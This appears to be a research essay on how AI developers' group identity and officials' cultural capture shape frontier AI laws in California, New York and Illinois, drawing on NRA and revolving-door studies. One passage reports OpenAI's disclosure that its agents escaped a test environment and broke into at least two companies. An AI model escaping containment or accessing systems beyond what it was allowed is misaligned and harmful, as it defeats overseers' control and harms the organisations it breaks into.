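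Lacombe looked for language that praised gun owners as a group or disparaged their opponents. Northwestern IPR reports that 80% of the editorials promoted a group identity. They called gun owners "law-abiding" and "patriotic", and supporters of regulation "fanatic" and "hysterical". In his own summary for Good Authority (2017), a political science site, Lacombe wrote that nearly three-quarters of the editorials presented gun regulation as an attack on gun owners' identity. The NRA said that the laws would disarm decent people more often than it made the technical argument that gun control doesn't reduce crime.

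Nearly two-thirds of the letters against gun control used similar language. Letters in favour of it seldom mentioned a community of gun-control supporters, and fewer than a quarter described how the law would affect the writer's identity. The pro-gun letters changed over the decades as the themes of the editorials changed. Gun Culture 2.0's *On “The Political Weaponization of Gun Owners” by the National Rifle Association*, a sympathetic gun owner's summary of the published article, adds that the flattering words appeared in the editorials before they did in the letters.

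This order supports Lacombe's view that the NRA shaped how gun owners saw themselves, but doesn't prove it. Editors and letter writers might both have picked up the language elsewhere, with the magazine printing it sooner. People who write to newspapers also care more than most, so the letters are better evidence about activists than about ordinary gun owners.

In a later study, *Gun Ownership as a Social Identity*, Lacombe, Howat and Rothschild (2019) used their own online survey and a Pew Research Center survey of gun owners. They found that people who had contact with the NRA or took part in social activities involving guns were more likely to have a social identity based on gun ownership. This identity predicted people's views on gun laws, how much the issue mattered to them and how likely they were to act against regulation, whether or not they owned a gun.

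Gun ownership is therefore a poor predictor of a person's politics. According to an interview in Scientific American, most American gun owners support some gun legislation. The owners most attached to their guns hold the most pro-gun views. The surveys can't show whether contact with the NRA strengthens gun-owner identity or whether people who already have that identity seek out the NRA.

Identity also creates problems for the organisation that promotes it. Lacombe (2021), in *A Culmination and a Crossroads*, explains that each NRA victory made the threat to gun owners less believable, so the NRA had reason to exaggerate the dangers and find new ones. It also tied itself so closely to the Republican Party that it struggled to attract first-time gun buyers with other politics. Defeats could help the NRA, which thrived after Congress passed gun laws in 1968 and the early 1990s because it could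 point to them as proof that gun owners were under attack.

### How far the comparison goes

A new state law would make some AI developers more active if they behaved like gun owners, but they are a much smaller group. LinkedIn lists about 26,000 employees at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's AI division combined, while the NRA's firearms programmes attract more than a million people a year. A strict rule could also affect the salaries and shares of developers' staff, whereas gun owners don't earn a living from owning guns. This makes it much harder to separate the effect of the staff's identity from that of their income.

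Start-up founders and open-source programmers are more like gun owners, because they are numerous and mostly exempt from frontier rules. A study would still have to separate their group loyalty from their fear that legislators will later extend the rules to them.

Some of the best-known texts addressed to AI developers read like NRA editorials. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* in 2023. It is written throughout in the voice of a "we" who believe in technology, and it counts existential risk and the precautionary principle among the ideas it calls the enemy. It also calls deaths that a slower AI industry fails to prevent a form of murder. Andreessen says his enemies are ideas rather than people, a distinction the NRA's editorials often didn't make.

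*The Little Tech Agenda*, which Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz published in 2024, presents start-ups as underdogs and calls bad government policy the greatest threat to them. This is an appeal to shared identity, but it also suits the firm's interests, because Andreessen Horowitz makes its money from start-ups. Readers can't tell from the text whether the two men believe this account, use it to serve those interests, or both.

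The word "builder" has a similar role to "law-abiding" in the NRA's editorials. Andreessen's 2020 essay *It's Time to Build* blamed America's poor preparation for the COVID-19 pandemic on a widespread failure to build. Lacombe observed that most of the NRA's favourite words had no inherent connection with guns. Building has no inherent connection with opposing audits either, since bridge builders accept inspections, so the two are linked only if campaigners make the connection and builders accept it.

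AI developers don't all share one identity, so regulation can threaten how some see themselves without threatening others. Open-source programmers have an older tradition to defend. In July 2026, a letter supporting open-weights models appealed to a long history of learning from and improving existing technology (Willison, 2026). Anthropic did not sign it and published its own position three days later. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that people could misuse models for cyberattacks or biological attacks. He called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation (training one model on another's output), but said Anthropic had never asked for a ban on open-weights models.

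These texts are all prominent and may not represent what developers usually read or write. Lacombe could measure change because he had nearly eighty years of editorials from one organisation and thousands of letters to newspapers from the same period. A comparable study of AI would need years of investors' newsletters, company blogs and developers' comments on proposed laws.

The AI safety community has an identity of its own. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the newsletter writer thezvi discusses "Pacing the Frontier", a July 2026 letter in which AI companies' staff asked for tools that could slow development later if needed. He calls the letter strong evidence of support for "us all not dying", which leaves its opponents in an awkward position. Some people see even this preparation as a step towards international tyranny, and he answers them with a joke rather than an argument. A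 group that believes it is protecting everyone's lives may find it hard to accept a weaker reporting deadline.

But members of the community also disagree with each other. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that AI could destroy humanity, went through the same letter clause by clause and complained that it was "softpedaling" the danger. thezvi agreed with some of this criticism. Despite his strong identification with the community, he endorsed the letter as a compromise because its milder wording had attracted more signatures.

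### What surveys show about entrepreneurs and researchers

David Broockman, Gregory Ferenstein and Neil Malhotra surveyed American technology entrepreneurs for a 2019 article. The entrepreneurs supported redistribution to the poor and liberal social policies, much as Democrats do, but they were conservative on regulation. Self-interest alone doesn't easily explain this combination, because higher taxes would cost them money too. The study attributed the pattern partly to general attitudes that entrepreneurs share.

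People can share attitudes without sharing an identity. Those who distrust regulation may be more likely to start companies, and they would hold that view whether or not they felt part of a group. The survey also came before any American frontier AI law and didn't cover the engineers and researchers at today's developers.

In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) compared the views of 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults in May 2024 on AI systems that could have feelings or perceptions of their own. The table shows the percentage of each group that agreed or disagreed with proposals for such systems. Where it gives only one figure, the remaining respondents may include people who disagreed with that view, were neutral or were unsure.

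| Proposal | Public | AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Governments should regulate them now | 66% agreed | 41% agreed, 40% disagreed |
| Governments should ban them | 31% agreed, 41% disagreed | 66% disagreed |
| Developers should never choose to build them | 41% agreed, 31% disagreed | 17% agreed, 59% disagreed |
| Developers should start putting safeguards in place now | 85% agreed | 68% agreed |
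| Governments should never regulate them | 70% disagreed | 78% disagreed |

Researchers were less supportive of immediate regulation than the public, but they opposed a permanent lack of rules at least as strongly. The two groups gave similar forecasts of when such systems would exist, so different timelines are unlikely to explain the gap. Researchers were less likely to think that the systems would be more dangerous to humanity than other AI, which might explain part of the gap. Group identity might also contribute, but Dreksler and colleagues didn't measure it.

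The researchers in this survey had published at leading AI conferences, and many people who publish there work at universities. Their views on AI with feelings may also differ from their views on audits or incident reports. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) reports that earlier surveys found broad support among AI experts for regulation and safety measures.

Public opinion doesn't look much like a clash of identities either. Lundgren and Tallberg found that neither political ideology nor trust in government predicted support for AI regulation across their seven countries. People who knew more about AI supported regulation more. Knowing about AI therefore doesn't automatically make people oppose rules on it, though this may not hold for people who build it for a living.

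### Staff who asked for limits

Staff at AI developers have repeatedly called for limits on their own industry. Current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked for protection against retaliation if they spoke up about serious risks, according to the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*. They said broad confidentiality agreements kept them from raising concerns outside their companies. California's SB 53 later gave some employees a right to sue over retaliation.

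Another letter shows that group feeling can support restrictions. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* describes staff at the two rival companies who wanted limits on military uses of AI. They accused American officials of trying to divide the companies by making each fear that the others would give in, and they wrote to create "shared understanding and solidarity". The out-group was the government, as in the NRA's editorials, but the signers wanted to keep limits that officials were pressing companies to drop.

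The largest appeal was "Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July 2026. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that its signers included senior executives. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down immediately. The letter set no threshold, duty, penalty or date, so unlike an audit bill, it did not request a stricter rule, only the means to make one possible later.

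thezvi gives a rough count of signers by company, using LinkedIn figures for the number of employees.

| Company | Signers | Employees | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google DeepMind and related Google staff | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

Anthropic's staff were about three times as likely to sign the letter as OpenAI's. Identity might explain this, since Anthropic presents itself as a safety-minded company. But it may also hire people who already worry about AI, and its chief executive signed, which made signing safer for its employees. OpenAI endorsed the letter too. About 96% of the employees in the table didn't sign, but they didn't necessarily disagree with it. Some may never have seen it, and many may do work that has little to do with frontier models.

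Signing the letter also did companies little harm. According to the letter, competition stops any one company or country from slowing down alone. A limit on pace that applied to everyone would remove that problem, and it might suit companies already in the lead. If an engineer supported an audit that only her own employer had to pay for, that would be better evidence that she puts safety above her company's interests.

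The timing fits Kunda's view that evidence limits what people can persuade themselves to believe. A week before the letter, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into at least two companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, who had been a leading supporter of faster AI development, then said that developers might have to pace it to give society time to adapt. Bad publicity could also have led him to say this, so his change of position doesn't prove that his beliefs changed.

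One signer's statement shows that people can change their position on policy and still identify with the same group. An OpenAI employee who posts as viemccoy told his "accelerationist followers" that he still shared their goal of ending death and disease. He promised to fight a permanent pause or a bureaucracy that never let anyone proceed. He seems to have expected some of his own side to see his signature as disloyal, and he defended it by appealing to values they shared.

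Other signers went further than the letter. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wanted stronger transparency in the United States about how companies train frontier models and use them internally, which would place a new duty on his employer. His colleague Micah Carroll wrote that the world might soon need an internationally coordinated slowdown or an indefinite ban on AI development. Identifying as a developer therefore doesn't commit people to supporting weak rules.

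### How to measure the effect

None of these studies or letters directly tests whether developers' group identity changes the regulation they want. Dreksler and colleagues compared opinions, Broockman and colleagues compared occupations and attitudes, and the letters show only what their signers were willing to endorse.

A direct test could start with the method Lacombe and colleagues used for gun owners. Researchers would ask engineers, founders and open-source programmers how strongly they identify with other developers, and record their employer, income, shares and beliefs about AI risk. If people with similar jobs, finances and beliefs still held different views on audits depending on how strongly they identified with other developers, identity would be a plausible reason.

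Researchers could go further with an experiment that shows randomly chosen developers the same audit bill in two versions, one that presents it as ordinary engineering practice and another that says developers can't be trusted. They could also vary whether the bill appears to come from fellow engineers or from outsiders. The audit would cost the same in each version, so lower support for the one that says developers can't be trusted would suggest that they care about their group's standing rather than money. Anonymity would reduce the incentive to answer tactically, though some developers would still say what they thought would help their side.

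## Shared identity between developers and officials

Officials who identify with developers may loosen a rule without being offered anything in return, which is a form of cultural capture. Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, used the idea to help explain why American bank regulators relaxed so many rules before the crash of 2007–2009.

In 2003, for example, one of these regulators proposed to override more of the state laws that applied to national banks. It received more than 2,700 comment letters, and the vast majority of those that weren't form letters opposed the plan, but the regulator kept the core of the plan. Its officials may have sincerely believed that uniform rules would make credit cheaper. Kwak asked why regulators so often sided with the banks when both sides had plausible arguments.

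### Group, status and acquaintance

Kwak argues that officials are more likely to adopt a position when it comes from someone they see as part of their own group, someone of higher status or someone in their social network. One lobbyist can be all three, for example if she went to the same law school as the official, earns several times his salary and has children at the same school as his.

How much officials identify with the companies they regulate depends partly on how they see their own job. A bank regulator who sees her job as keeping markets efficient will be more open to a bank's arguments than one who sees it as protecting ordinary people from large companies. In 2010, when staff setting up a new consumer agency visited a large financial institution, an executive there introduced himself to someone he took for a member of their team. "No, I'm one of you," the person replied, and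 explained that they worked for an existing bank regulator.

Officials' group identity can also make rules stricter. Kwak contrasts bank regulators with the Environmental Protection Agency, which attracts people who already care about protecting the environment. Some critics accuse the agency of being captured by environmental groups.

Status can earn people deference on subjects they know little about. In one experiment, researchers labelled some players "stars" after a trivia quiz, effectively at random, and those players got better offers in a bargaining game. Kwak also cites a society where people listen to great turtle hunters on public affairs. An engineer who has trained a frontier model is worth listening to on how training works, but that doesn't make him an authority on how China would respond to an American audit law. A famous scientist who warns of catastrophe may get the same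 undeserved deference when she recommends a particular penalty.

People also find it harder to act against somebody they meet regularly. The blogger Steve Randy Waldman left a friendly meeting at the U.S. Treasury with more sympathy for its officials and wrote that he had "been corrupted, a little", although the only material benefit he received was cookies. Companies can afford to keep visiting officials after public attention has moved on. In early 2011, the head of the American derivatives regulator estimated that large institutions and corporations accounted for more than 90% of the 475 meetings the agency had held in five months.

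An official's past work with one side can change how strict a rule is, even if nobody pays him or gives him new evidence. Suppose he must set a deadline for reporting AI incidents. A developer recommends 15 days, a safety organisation recommends three, and he can't tell who is right. If he gives their advice equal weight, he will choose nine days. If he gives the developer's advice three times as much weight because they used to work together, he will choose 12. If he instead used to work with the safety organisation and favours its advice by the same amount, he will choose six.

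An expert who persuades an official honestly gives a reason that would be just as good coming from a stranger, such as records of how long past investigations took. One check is whether the official would accept the same memo with a different name on it. But officials often can't assess the evidence themselves, and it can be sensible to rely on people they know. Kwak expects cultural capture to matter most when an issue is complex and the agency has little capacity to study it. He adds that it may be harder to undo than bribery. An official who sold a decision would switch sides for a better offer, while one who identifies with an industry may not realise why its arguments seem so convincing.

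Kwak concedes that in most cases nobody can prove that cultural capture decided the outcome. His evidence comes from laboratory experiments and the history of bank regulation, so it makes the explanation plausible but does not measure how much cultural capture mattered.

### A survey of Dutch supervisors

In *I Just Cannot Get You Out of My Head*, Veltrop and de Haan (2014) tried to measure directly how strongly officials identified with the financial sector, by surveying 254 supervisors at the Dutch central bank and financial markets authority. Respondents rated a set of statements, including one about whether criticism of the sector felt like a personal insult. About half of Dutch supervisors had come from the financial industry.

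Supervisors who had worked longer in finance identified with it more, but the link was weak (a correlation of 0.17). Veltrop and de Haan also found that supervisors who identified more with finance reported slightly worse performance at work, after adjusting for other differences such as how strongly they identified with their profession. Performance was about a sixth of a standard deviation lower for each standard deviation increase in identification with finance. Without the adjustments, the correlation was only −0.05, too small to distinguish from zero. Among supervisors with a strong professional identity, identifying with finance was not linked to worse performance.

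In the survey, supervisors estimated how their boss would rate them on matters such as completing assigned duties. A lenient supervisor could do well on these, so the survey didn't measure leniency. The estimates were also only weakly related to the supervisors' formal annual reviews. The results therefore support the claim that industry experience is associated with some loyalty to the industry, but they are poor evidence that this loyalty weakens supervision.

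Supervisors' identification with finance did not weaken after they took the job. If anything, those who had been in the job longer identified with it slightly more.

### Tough or lenient before the next job

The revolving door is the movement of staff between government and the companies it regulates. Researchers have mostly studied it as a question of careers rather than identity, and they make two opposite predictions. Officials who want a job in the industry might go easy on future employers. But if employers want people who understand the rules, officials might enforce them strictly to show their skill.

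deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014), in *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?*, found more support for the second prediction. They followed 336 lawyers who worked on 284 accounting cases at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets. About 31% of the lawyers left for private law firms. Those who joined firms that often defended clients against the SEC had been tougher while they worked there. Moving from the median firm to one at the 75th percentile of SEC specialisation went with 28% higher damages in the lawyer's earlier cases. The study found some signs of leniency among lawyers based in Washington who later joined such firms.

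It also found no systematic difference between SEC lawyers who had come from private firms and those who had not. This counts against the idea that people bring sympathy for an industry into government, although the data on earlier careers were more limited.

Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, found that American bank regulators both hired and lost more staff when enforcement was intense. They concluded that the pattern fits a demand for expertise better than an exchange of favours. *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators* reports that financial firms' shares rose by an average of 0.6%, relative to their industry, on the day they announced hiring a former regulator. Either expertise or favours could explain the rise, because both are worth money to a firm.

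Most studies identify these officials only after they have left. A company may have hired a lenient official because she already shared its views, and she may never have changed a decision to please it. Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao (2023), in *Closing the Revolving Door*, avoided this problem by studying people who were still in government. Senior federal employees who earn above a salary threshold ($172,400 in 2021) can't contact their former agency on official business for a year after they leave. In 33 agencies, unusually many employees earned just under the threshold. Kalmenovitz and colleagues estimate that 49% of staff in these agencies gave up about $6,400 each to avoid the ban.

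The SEC was exempt from the ban until 2013. Once the ban applied, SEC lawyers above the threshold had less to gain from leaving, and they took more enforcement action. This suggests that the hope of a good outside job had made them more lenient.

The two SEC studies don't necessarily conflict. deHaan and colleagues examined only cases that the SEC filed, so they could not observe those it chose not to bring. A lawyer might bring fewer cases but fight hard in the ones she brings, because they display her skill. Neither study tests cultural capture, because wanting a better job is a material motive.

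Other evidence comes closer to Kwak's argument about social networks. SEC staff send companies comment letters about their financial filings, and a company may then have to amend the filing. *The SEC Revolving Door and Comment Letters* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) reports that companies using former SEC lawyers had about 32% lower odds of amending than companies using other lawyers. If half of the other companies amended, about 40% of those with former SEC lawyers would. Lawyers who had left the SEC recently accounted for the difference, which suggests that knowing current staff helped. But recent leavers would also know best what SEC staff currently wanted, so they may just have written better replies.

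Officials may also lack ties to one side of a dispute. ProMarket describes a search for lawyers who had moved between the SEC's enforcement division and the law firms that sue companies on behalf of shareholders. None of the enforcement lawyers identified from 2015 had left for traditional shareholder-side work, and only five of those identified from 2019 had previously done such work. The limited movement may be a sign of cultural capture, but pay or working conditions could also explain it.

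Kwak suggested longer bans on lobbying a former agency, partly to weaken officials' identification with the industry. But Kalmenovitz and colleagues estimate that extending the one-year ban to two years would reduce leniency by only 0.5% and make government jobs slightly less attractive. Veltrop and de Haan doubt that waiting periods weaken this identification much, since it persists for years. They would rather strengthen supervisors' pride in their own profession.

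### Careers that cross between AI and government

The evidence on AI is much thinner. None of the studies above covers the officials who write frontier AI rules, and the cases below are a few prominent careers rather than a representative sample. To show that a tie affected a rule, a researcher would have to identify the tie, find a decision the official made, and compare that decision with the official's earlier statements about such rules.

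In December 2024, Donald Trump chose the venture capitalist David Sacks as his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, and Sriram Krishnan, who had just left Andreessen Horowitz, as a senior adviser on AI policy. Colonnello, Koetter and colleagues (2022) call the equivalent move from banks to the agencies that supervise them the "reverse revolving door". They note that it may bring in expertise or lead to favours for former colleagues.

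On his first day in office, Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI, which had required developers of the largest models to report safety test results to the government. This loosened frontier regulation, but the Republican platform had promised the repeal in July 2024, five months before either appointment. Investors may have influenced the platform, but that would be ordinary political influence rather than an official's sympathy for his old colleagues.

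Presidents usually appoint people who agree with them, which makes selection hard to tell apart from influence. Suppose a president who wants light rules has 100 candidates, half of them from the AI industry. If 80% of the industry candidates and 40% of the others favour light rules, the president can choose from 40 like-minded people from industry and 20 from elsewhere. An administration chosen from these 60 would be about two-thirds industry people and would write light rules, even if nobody's views had changed. Kwak makes a similar point about finance, where presidents from Ronald Reagan onwards could appoint officials who had wanted looser rules long before they came to Washington.

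When officials are selected for views they already hold, a decision in line with those views is weak evidence that their ties to developers while in office mattered. For example, if a venture capitalist who had always opposed audits blocked one, his decision would be little evidence of such influence. The evidence would be stronger if he had supported audits until he began meeting developers every week, although he might also have learned something from them. Selection is still compatible with earlier cultural influence, because years in an industry may have shaped the views that made a candidate attractive.

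When an official leaves to join a developer, it raises the question of whether they favoured that developer while in office. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the U.S. AI Safety Institute, joined Anthropic in 2025. While she was director, the institute agreed with both Anthropic and OpenAI to test their models before release. The agreements were voluntary and the institute could not penalise anyone, so there is no enforcement record to check for leniency. The agreements themselves show no sign of favouritism, since they included OpenAI, which did not hire her.

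A former official's new job may also have little to do with the old one. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) counts 495 directors and executives of large American companies who had worked in government. Only 128 of them had moved within the same sector.

Cédric O, France's junior minister for digital affairs until 2022, later advised the French developer Mistral and held shares in it. Mistral was founded in 2023, so other officials were in office when it sought looser treatment under the European Union's AI Act. If those officials trusted Mistral's arguments more because a former colleague made them, that would fit Kwak's account. But France already had an economic reason to protect a promising national company, and O had promoted French start-ups as a minister. The government might have taken the same position if he had never joined Mistral.

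People who want stricter rules have ties to officials too. The Horizon Institute for Public Service has placed fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies, with money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that also funds AI safety organisations. A fellow may become a trusted colleague and the office's only expert on AI, which could make a bill stricter in the ways Kwak describes. But fellows don't vote on bills, and people who worry about AI are probably more likely to apply for fellowships. A legislator who already wants a strict law may take on a fellow to help write it, in which case the fellow's work is a subsidy to an ally rather than a source of cultural capture.

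The same doubt applies to the company-funded technical staff whom some of Wei and colleagues' interviewees described. Researchers could compare offices that hosted such staff with offices that requested them but got none. Since both groups would have wanted the help, selection would be a less likely explanation for any later difference in their bills.

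## What happened to state bills in California, New York, Colorado and Illinois

Legislatures publish successive drafts of a bill, and companies often request changes in letters. Comparing the letters with the drafts shows who asked for a change and whether later drafts came closer to what they requested. A match doesn't prove influence, because a governor may have wanted the same change, or a committee may have been correcting a mistake.

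The table compares six texts on frontier AI. It leaves out Colorado's laws, which mainly regulate particular uses of AI, such as hiring, rather than frontier models.

| Text | Who is covered | Main duties | Enforcer | Largest penalties | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047, introduced February 2024 | Models above 10²⁶ operations, or with similar abilities | Rule out dangerous abilities before training, or adopt safeguards; report incidents within 72 hours | Attorney general, advised by a new state division | 10% of development cost, then 30% | No delay |
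| SB 1047, passed August 2024 and vetoed | Models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in computing cost | Take reasonable care; release nothing that poses an unreasonable risk; yearly audit; report within 72 hours | Attorney general | 10% of computing cost, then 30%, only after harm or an imminent threat | Audits and these penalties from January 2026 |
| California SB 53, signed September 2025 | Models above 10²⁶ operations; heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework; report within 15 days | Attorney general | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
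| New York RAISE Act, passed June 2025 | Models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in computing cost | Publish a safety protocol; release nothing that poses an unreasonable risk; report within 72 hours | Attorney general | $10 million, then $30 million | Before 2027 |
| RAISE Act, rewritten March 2026 | As in SB 53 | Mostly those of SB 53, but report within 72 hours | Attorney general; a new state office can add rules | $1 million, then $3 million | January 2027 |
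| Illinois SB 315, signed July 2026 | As in SB 53 | Those of SB 53, plus a yearly audit; report within 72 hours | Attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million | January 2027; frameworks and audits from January 2028 |

### SB 1047 from first draft to final text

Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. His first draft, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (California Legislature, 2024), required developers to decide before training a model whether they could "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability, such as helping to build a weapon that causes mass casualties. Developers that could do so had to certify it under penalty of perjury. Others could still train their models but had to protect them from theft, be able to shut them down, follow state guidance and hold off on training if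 an unreasonable risk remained. A new Frontier Model Division would write standards and charge fees to cover its costs.

The state Senate passed the bill by 32 votes to 1. In June, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) proposed many amendments. Its analysis opens with the letter in which current and former AI company employees warned about the technology's risks, so developers' staff helped make the case for a bill that some of their employers opposed. Three advocacy groups sponsored the bill: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations led the opposition.

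Two of the Chamber's written objections had opposite results. By then the bill exempted developers who could show, before training a model, that it would not be dangerous. The Chamber pointed out that nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet. The committee responded by removing the exemption, so every developer of a covered model would have to follow all the rules. The Chamber also complained that developers of open-source models could not shut down copies on other people's computers. The committee gave the Chamber much of what it wanted on this point by limiting the shutdown duty to models that the developer controls.

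The committee also made outside audits compulsory. From 2028, a developer would have needed a certificate from a state-accredited auditor before releasing a covered model. That is close to a licence from a private body, although the committee denied that the bill created a licensing system.

Developers won their largest concessions in August. Anthropic had proposed changes in a "Support If Amended" letter to Assemblymember Buffy Wicks on 23 July, according to the Los Angeles Times (2024). The company asked the state to rely on deterrence instead of prescribing safety measures in advance. Developers would choose their own precautions and be held responsible for any catastrophe they caused.

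Nathan Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* describes the changes Wiener made three weeks later. Calvin worked for one of the bill's sponsors, so he had reason to present the changes as reasonable compromises, but the bill texts confirm the main ones. Under the amended bill, the attorney general could seek civil penalties from developers only for violations that caused harm or an imminent threat. Wiener also removed the Frontier Model Division from the bill. The division's detailed guidance had been one of Anthropic's central concerns.

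Anthropic did not get everything it wanted. In a second letter, Anthropic (2024) complained that the bill still allowed some enforcement before any harm occurred, through the audits and the powers of the Government Operations Agency, which had inherited the division's most important tasks. But it thought the bill could do a good deal to prevent serious risks.

The August text followed Anthropic's letter closely, but the letter may not have prompted the changes. In June, a month before Anthropic wrote, Wiener had promised the Assembly committee that he would restructure the enforcement rules. The letter may have influenced how he restructured them.

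Other changes helped smaller companies and programmers. Anyone who spent less than $10 million on computing power to fine-tune somebody else's model would have no duties under the bill. Wiener also dropped a rule that would have required developers and cloud companies to publish uniform prices, after start-ups and larger companies warned of unintended consequences.

Some concessions changed the politics of the bill more than its strictness. Wiener removed the penalty of perjury, but other laws already covered false documents submitted to a public agency. The Brookings commentary *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024) lists perjury among the provisions that opponents had described inaccurately, along with the shutdown duty and the range of developers covered. Wiener may have dropped the perjury clause because it had become easy to attack.

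Several changes made the bill stricter. Developers would have to publish their safety protocols and audit reports, with some redactions, instead of only sending them to the state. Auditors would have to follow binding state rules and could face penalties for lying. Under the version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) that reached the governor, audits would begin in 2026 instead of 2028, although developers would no longer need an auditor's certificate to release a model. The amendments weakened the penalties but opened developers' safety work to more outside scrutiny.

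### Developers who wanted changes and opponents who wanted a veto

Anthropic tried to improve SB 1047, while much of the industry tried to stop it. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) argued in a letter to Wiener on 2 August that the bill would hinder innovation and investment and weaken America's technological lead. OpenAI, Google and Meta also opposed it, and OpenAI said that Congress, not the states, should regulate frontier AI. Elon Musk, who owned the rival developer xAI, supported the bill.

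Computer scientists were divided too. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, backed the bill, and Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University opposed it.

Some of these opponents worked outside the industry. On 19 August, House Science Committee Democrats (2024) wrote to the speaker of the California Assembly that they welcomed the added flexibility and clarity but still saw "substantial problems with the underlying construct of the bill". Objections from members of Governor Gavin Newsom's own party may have worried him more than a trade association's complaints.

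Researchers can check Anthropic's requests against particular clauses, but they can't do this with objections to the whole bill, because only its defeat would satisfy the objectors. The opponents also needed to persuade far fewer people, because Newsom alone could block the final bill after both chambers passed it in late August.

### Newsom's veto and SB 53

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it could therefore give the public "a false sense of security". He also complained that the bill lacked an empirical basis and applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, whether or not anybody used it in a risky setting.

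He did not accept every industry argument. He rejected the claim that there was no problem to solve, and he contradicted OpenAI's case for leaving the matter to Washington by writing that rules for California alone "may well be warranted" if Congress did not act.

Newsom's complaint about SB 1047's coverage does not explain his veto well. Taken literally, the complaint meant that he wanted a law that also covered smaller models and depended more on how people used them. But a year later he signed SB 53, which also covers only the largest models, reserves its heavier duties for companies with high revenue, and applies whether or not anyone uses the model in a risky setting.

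The biggest difference between SB 1047 and SB 53 is how much they demand of developers. SB 53 has no ban on releasing dangerous models, no shutdown duty and no audit requirement. These omissions fit the industry's complaint that SB 1047 was too burdensome. After the veto, CalChamber (2024) thanked Newsom and said the bill would have put California's position as the global hub of AI innovation at risk. Newsom had opened his veto message by noting that the state was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. He may have worried about losing them even if no one had lobbied him.

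SB 53 better addresses some of Newsom's other objections to SB 1047. When he vetoed SB 1047, he asked Li and other academics to help develop better rules. In their June 2025 report, they recommended more disclosure, protection for whistleblowers and outside checks on developers. The California Governor's Office (2025) notes that SB 53 requires the state's technology department to recommend updates every year, which answers his worry that a fixed law would fall behind the technology. A badly chosen threshold also does less damage in a law that mostly requires disclosure. But Newsom chose Li after she had opposed SB 1047, and a different group might have recommended stronger duties.

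SB 53 is stricter than the vetoed version of SB 1047 in at least one respect, since it allows civil penalties for some violations that cause no harm. Suppose a large developer spends $500 million on a model, excluding wages, with $200 million of that going to computing power, and then ignores its duty to write a safety plan. If nothing goes wrong, the February draft of SB 1047 allowed a penalty of up to $50 million for a first violation. The vetoed version allowed no civil penalty, though the attorney general could have asked a court to order the developer to comply. SB 53 allows up to $1 million. If the missing plan led to somebody's death, the limits would be $50 million under the February draft, $20 million under the vetoed version and $1 million under SB 53, excluding compensation.

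SB 53 makes it easier to punish developers for violations that haven't yet hurt anyone, which Anthropic had argued against in 2024. It also lets developers write their own safety frameworks, which is close to what Anthropic had requested. Anthropic already published such a policy, so the law would require it to change relatively little. Anthropic was the only major AI company to back the bill publicly, according to Axios' *Newsom signs major California AI bill* (2025).

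OpenAI had argued against state-by-state rules, but it responded more warmly to the new law, SB 53, than to SB 1047. SiliconANGLE (2025) quotes an OpenAI spokesperson who called SB 53 "a critical path toward harmonization with the federal government" if the state implemented it correctly. This suggests that OpenAI could tolerate the milder duties, but doesn't show that it had requested them.

### New York's rewrite

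In New York, the governor changed a strict bill instead of rejecting it. The state legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, with the same thresholds for computing power and cost as SB 1047 and maximum penalties of $10 million and $30 million. SB 1047 would have set its maximum penalties at 10% and 30% of a model's computing costs. Those penalties would have equaled New York's for a $100 million model, the cheapest SB 1047 covered, and been ten times as high for a $1 billion model.

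Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the condition that legislators amend it, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amendments replaced much of the text with language from California's law, including its revenue test, and removed the ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk.

Andrews, writing for a privacy professionals' association, reports that the changes followed pressure from the technology industry, while the sponsors wanted stronger safeguards. One sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores, later became a target of industry-funded election spending.

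Hochul gave a different reason in her memorandum, objecting that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). That could explain why she wanted clearer duties but not why she wanted lower fines, since a $10 million penalty is as specific as a $1 million one.

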